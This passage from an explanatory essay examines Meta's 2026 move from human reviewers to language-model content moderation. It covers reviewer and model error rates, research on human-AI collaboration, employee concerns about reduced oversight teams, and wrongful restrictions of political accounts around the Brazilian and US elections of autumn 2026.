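| The model alone | 1,450 | 30,550 | 5% |
| One reviewer | 1,305 | 1,528 | 46% |
| Majority of three reviewers | 1,409 | 221 | 86% |

Even with a fairly accurate reviewer, more than half of the removals would be wrong, because the reviewer sees far more harmless tweets than hateful ones. A majority vote of three reviewers does far better, because two people must make the same mistake for a harmless tweet to be removed. But this works only if their mistakes are independent. If a post contains a reclaimed slur that none of the three understands, they will all get it wrong, as both of Meta's reviewers did with the wampum belt post.

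Reviewers may also repeat the model's mistakes if they can see its answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with help from a model of similar ability. The help improved their accuracy. Explanations of the model's answers did not improve accuracy further, but made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. None of these tasks was moderation, but the risk is at least as great for a moderator who has 36 seconds for each post.

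Explanations can still save time. *Explainability and hate speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested them with professional moderators. Structured explanations reduced decision time by a modest 7.4%, though faster decisions are not necessarily better. Generic explanations did not affect speed, and moderators often ignored them.

People can also decide in advance when to trust the model, which Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call "conditional delegation" in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. In their experiment, participants wrote rules describing the kinds of comment the model seemed to handle reliably, and the model acted only on comments that matched a rule. The results were promising, and the method needs far less labour than checking every flag. A moderator could let the model act on explicit threats but not on posts that contain a reclaimed slur. But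 the moderator must know where the model fails, and people who don't speak a dialect may not notice that the model misreads it.

Adding a person does not always help. Michelle Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better. If language models do make fewer mistakes than reviewers, having a reviewer check every decision could make moderation worse. It would then make more sense to send reviewers only the kinds of post they judge better than the model does.

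### Meta replaces reviewers

Meta argues that its models are already better for much of this work. In March 2026, it announced that it would introduce more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against account closures. Meta had used language models more cautiously in 2025. One of their jobs was to take posts out of the review queue if they very probably broke no rule, so a mistake could leave a harmful post up but couldn't remove a harmless one.

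*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that language models had taken over about half of review requests by June. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% for some types of violation by the end of the year. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026) adds that sources expected the change to save billions of dollars and considered this the main motive, which Meta denies.

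Meta's main evidence is two averages from a company statement, which said that its new systems "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" and find 10% more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If human reviewers are wrong in 10% of their removals, 13% fewer mistakes would reduce that to 8.7%, a modest improvement. Meta has not published the error rates behind the 13% figure.

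Meta describes its testing in general terms. It compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and uses the model only once it has consistently done better than the existing system. Meta also says it evaluates fairness, but it gives no sample sizes and no results by language or group. The detailed examples in its March announcement concern scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation. For solicitation, the models found twice as many violations as reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. None of the examples concerns hate speech, where the right answer depends much more on context.

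Replacing reviewers with a model can lower the average error rate while raising it for some people. Suppose reviewers make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language. A model makes mistakes on 8% of posts in widely used languages, which make up 90% of all posts, and on 15% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15%, or 8.7%. That is 13% lower than the reviewers' rate, but people who write in the less common languages face 50% more mistakes.

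Meta's models can work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. That should help people whom moderation used to neglect, but a model can work in a language and still make mistakes in it. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* calls for continual evaluation of how automated moderation works for the most vulnerable and at-risk users. Publishing error rates by language and group would be the obvious way for Meta to show that it does this.

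According to heise, the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. They may therefore repeat reviewers' mistakes, and comparing the models' decisions with reviewers' decisions might not reveal those mistakes.

Meta's published precision figures give some support to its case. Precision did not fall on either platform while models took over half of the review requests, and on Instagram it seems to have risen from a little over 87% to about 92%. Other changes may explain the rise, and the figures do not separate decisions by models from decisions by people. The figures still make it unlikely that the new systems have greatly increased the average share of removals that are wrong, but they can't rule out a large increase for one language or one rule.

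### What Meta's employees describe

Some Meta staff disagree with the company's account. An insider told the *Financial Times* that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that the company supervises them too little, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In November 2026, several unnamed employees told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and often take down posts they should leave up. One said that automated systems can make mistakes on a larger scale because they work faster than people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026).

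The employees also described cuts to the teams that are supposed to correct such mistakes. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the *Guardian*'s report of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. One employee tried to report problems to particular teams and found that they no longer existed. In January 2025, Meta had promised to add staff to review appeals. In May 2026 it announced 8,000 job cuts, some of them in the teams responsible for safety, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026).

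These accounts include no error rates, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs have reason to be critical. But the accounts don't necessarily contradict Meta's figures, which are only averages. Each mistake also does more harm if nobody is left to correct it.

Counts by outside groups are suggestive at best. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites Repro Uncensored, a group that recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a sixfold increase in the monthly rate. However, the count depends on which cases the group hears about, and it does not show which takedowns were mistakes or whether a language model made the decisions.

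It is hard to tell what caused a wrongful account closure. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers that Meta closed for supposed fraud. A week after the owner appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. When the *New York Times* asked Meta about five such closures, the company said its older tools had made all of them. If so, the closures are evidence that a poor appeals process can leave an automated mistake in place, but not evidence against the new models. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta for human review.

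### The elections of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Meta wrongly restricted political accounts in Brazil and the United States. Wallace describes these cases as examples of automated systems failing during an election. It is much less clear whether they involved the kind of text classifier that mistakes harmless posts for hate speech.

The campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court on 10 October that Meta's algorithms favoured his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. One example was a comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner", which Meta's automatic translation changed to "future president". This was a translation error, not a moderation error. The campaign also alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. According to the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo*, Meta staff acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts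 had faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's had not. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. It is unclear from this explanation whether a classifier had judged the text of any post.

In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, at the height of a national day of action on 17 October. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators were locked out for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, then said the next day that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Both explanations concern the account's behaviour, so if either is true, a text classifier probably played no part. The coalition also received unconfirmed reports that posts about No Kings and early voting were restricted or hard to find, which could involve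 a text classifier.

Meta also blamed its automated systems for taking down the page of a Senate candidate in Florida. Such an error could come from a text classifier or from the tools that detect spam, impersonation or stolen accounts.

So none of these cases shows that language models misjudge political speech more often than reviewers do. They are relevant to how quickly a person can correct a machine. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that Wallace cites, called relying on automated and crowdsourced systems during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition".

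Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or face a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day, and later gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either of them. Meta replied with a list of 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. The electoral prosecutor's office said Meta had still not fully complied, partly because it had not explained how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. By early November, the court had not decided whether to impose a fine.

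The promise shows that Meta can provide fast human review when a court demands it, but it covers only the advertising accounts of two campaigns. Meta has no such deadline for ordinary users, and for some posts even two hours would be too long. The No Kings account was back online in 90 minutes, but it had been offline during the busiest part of the day.
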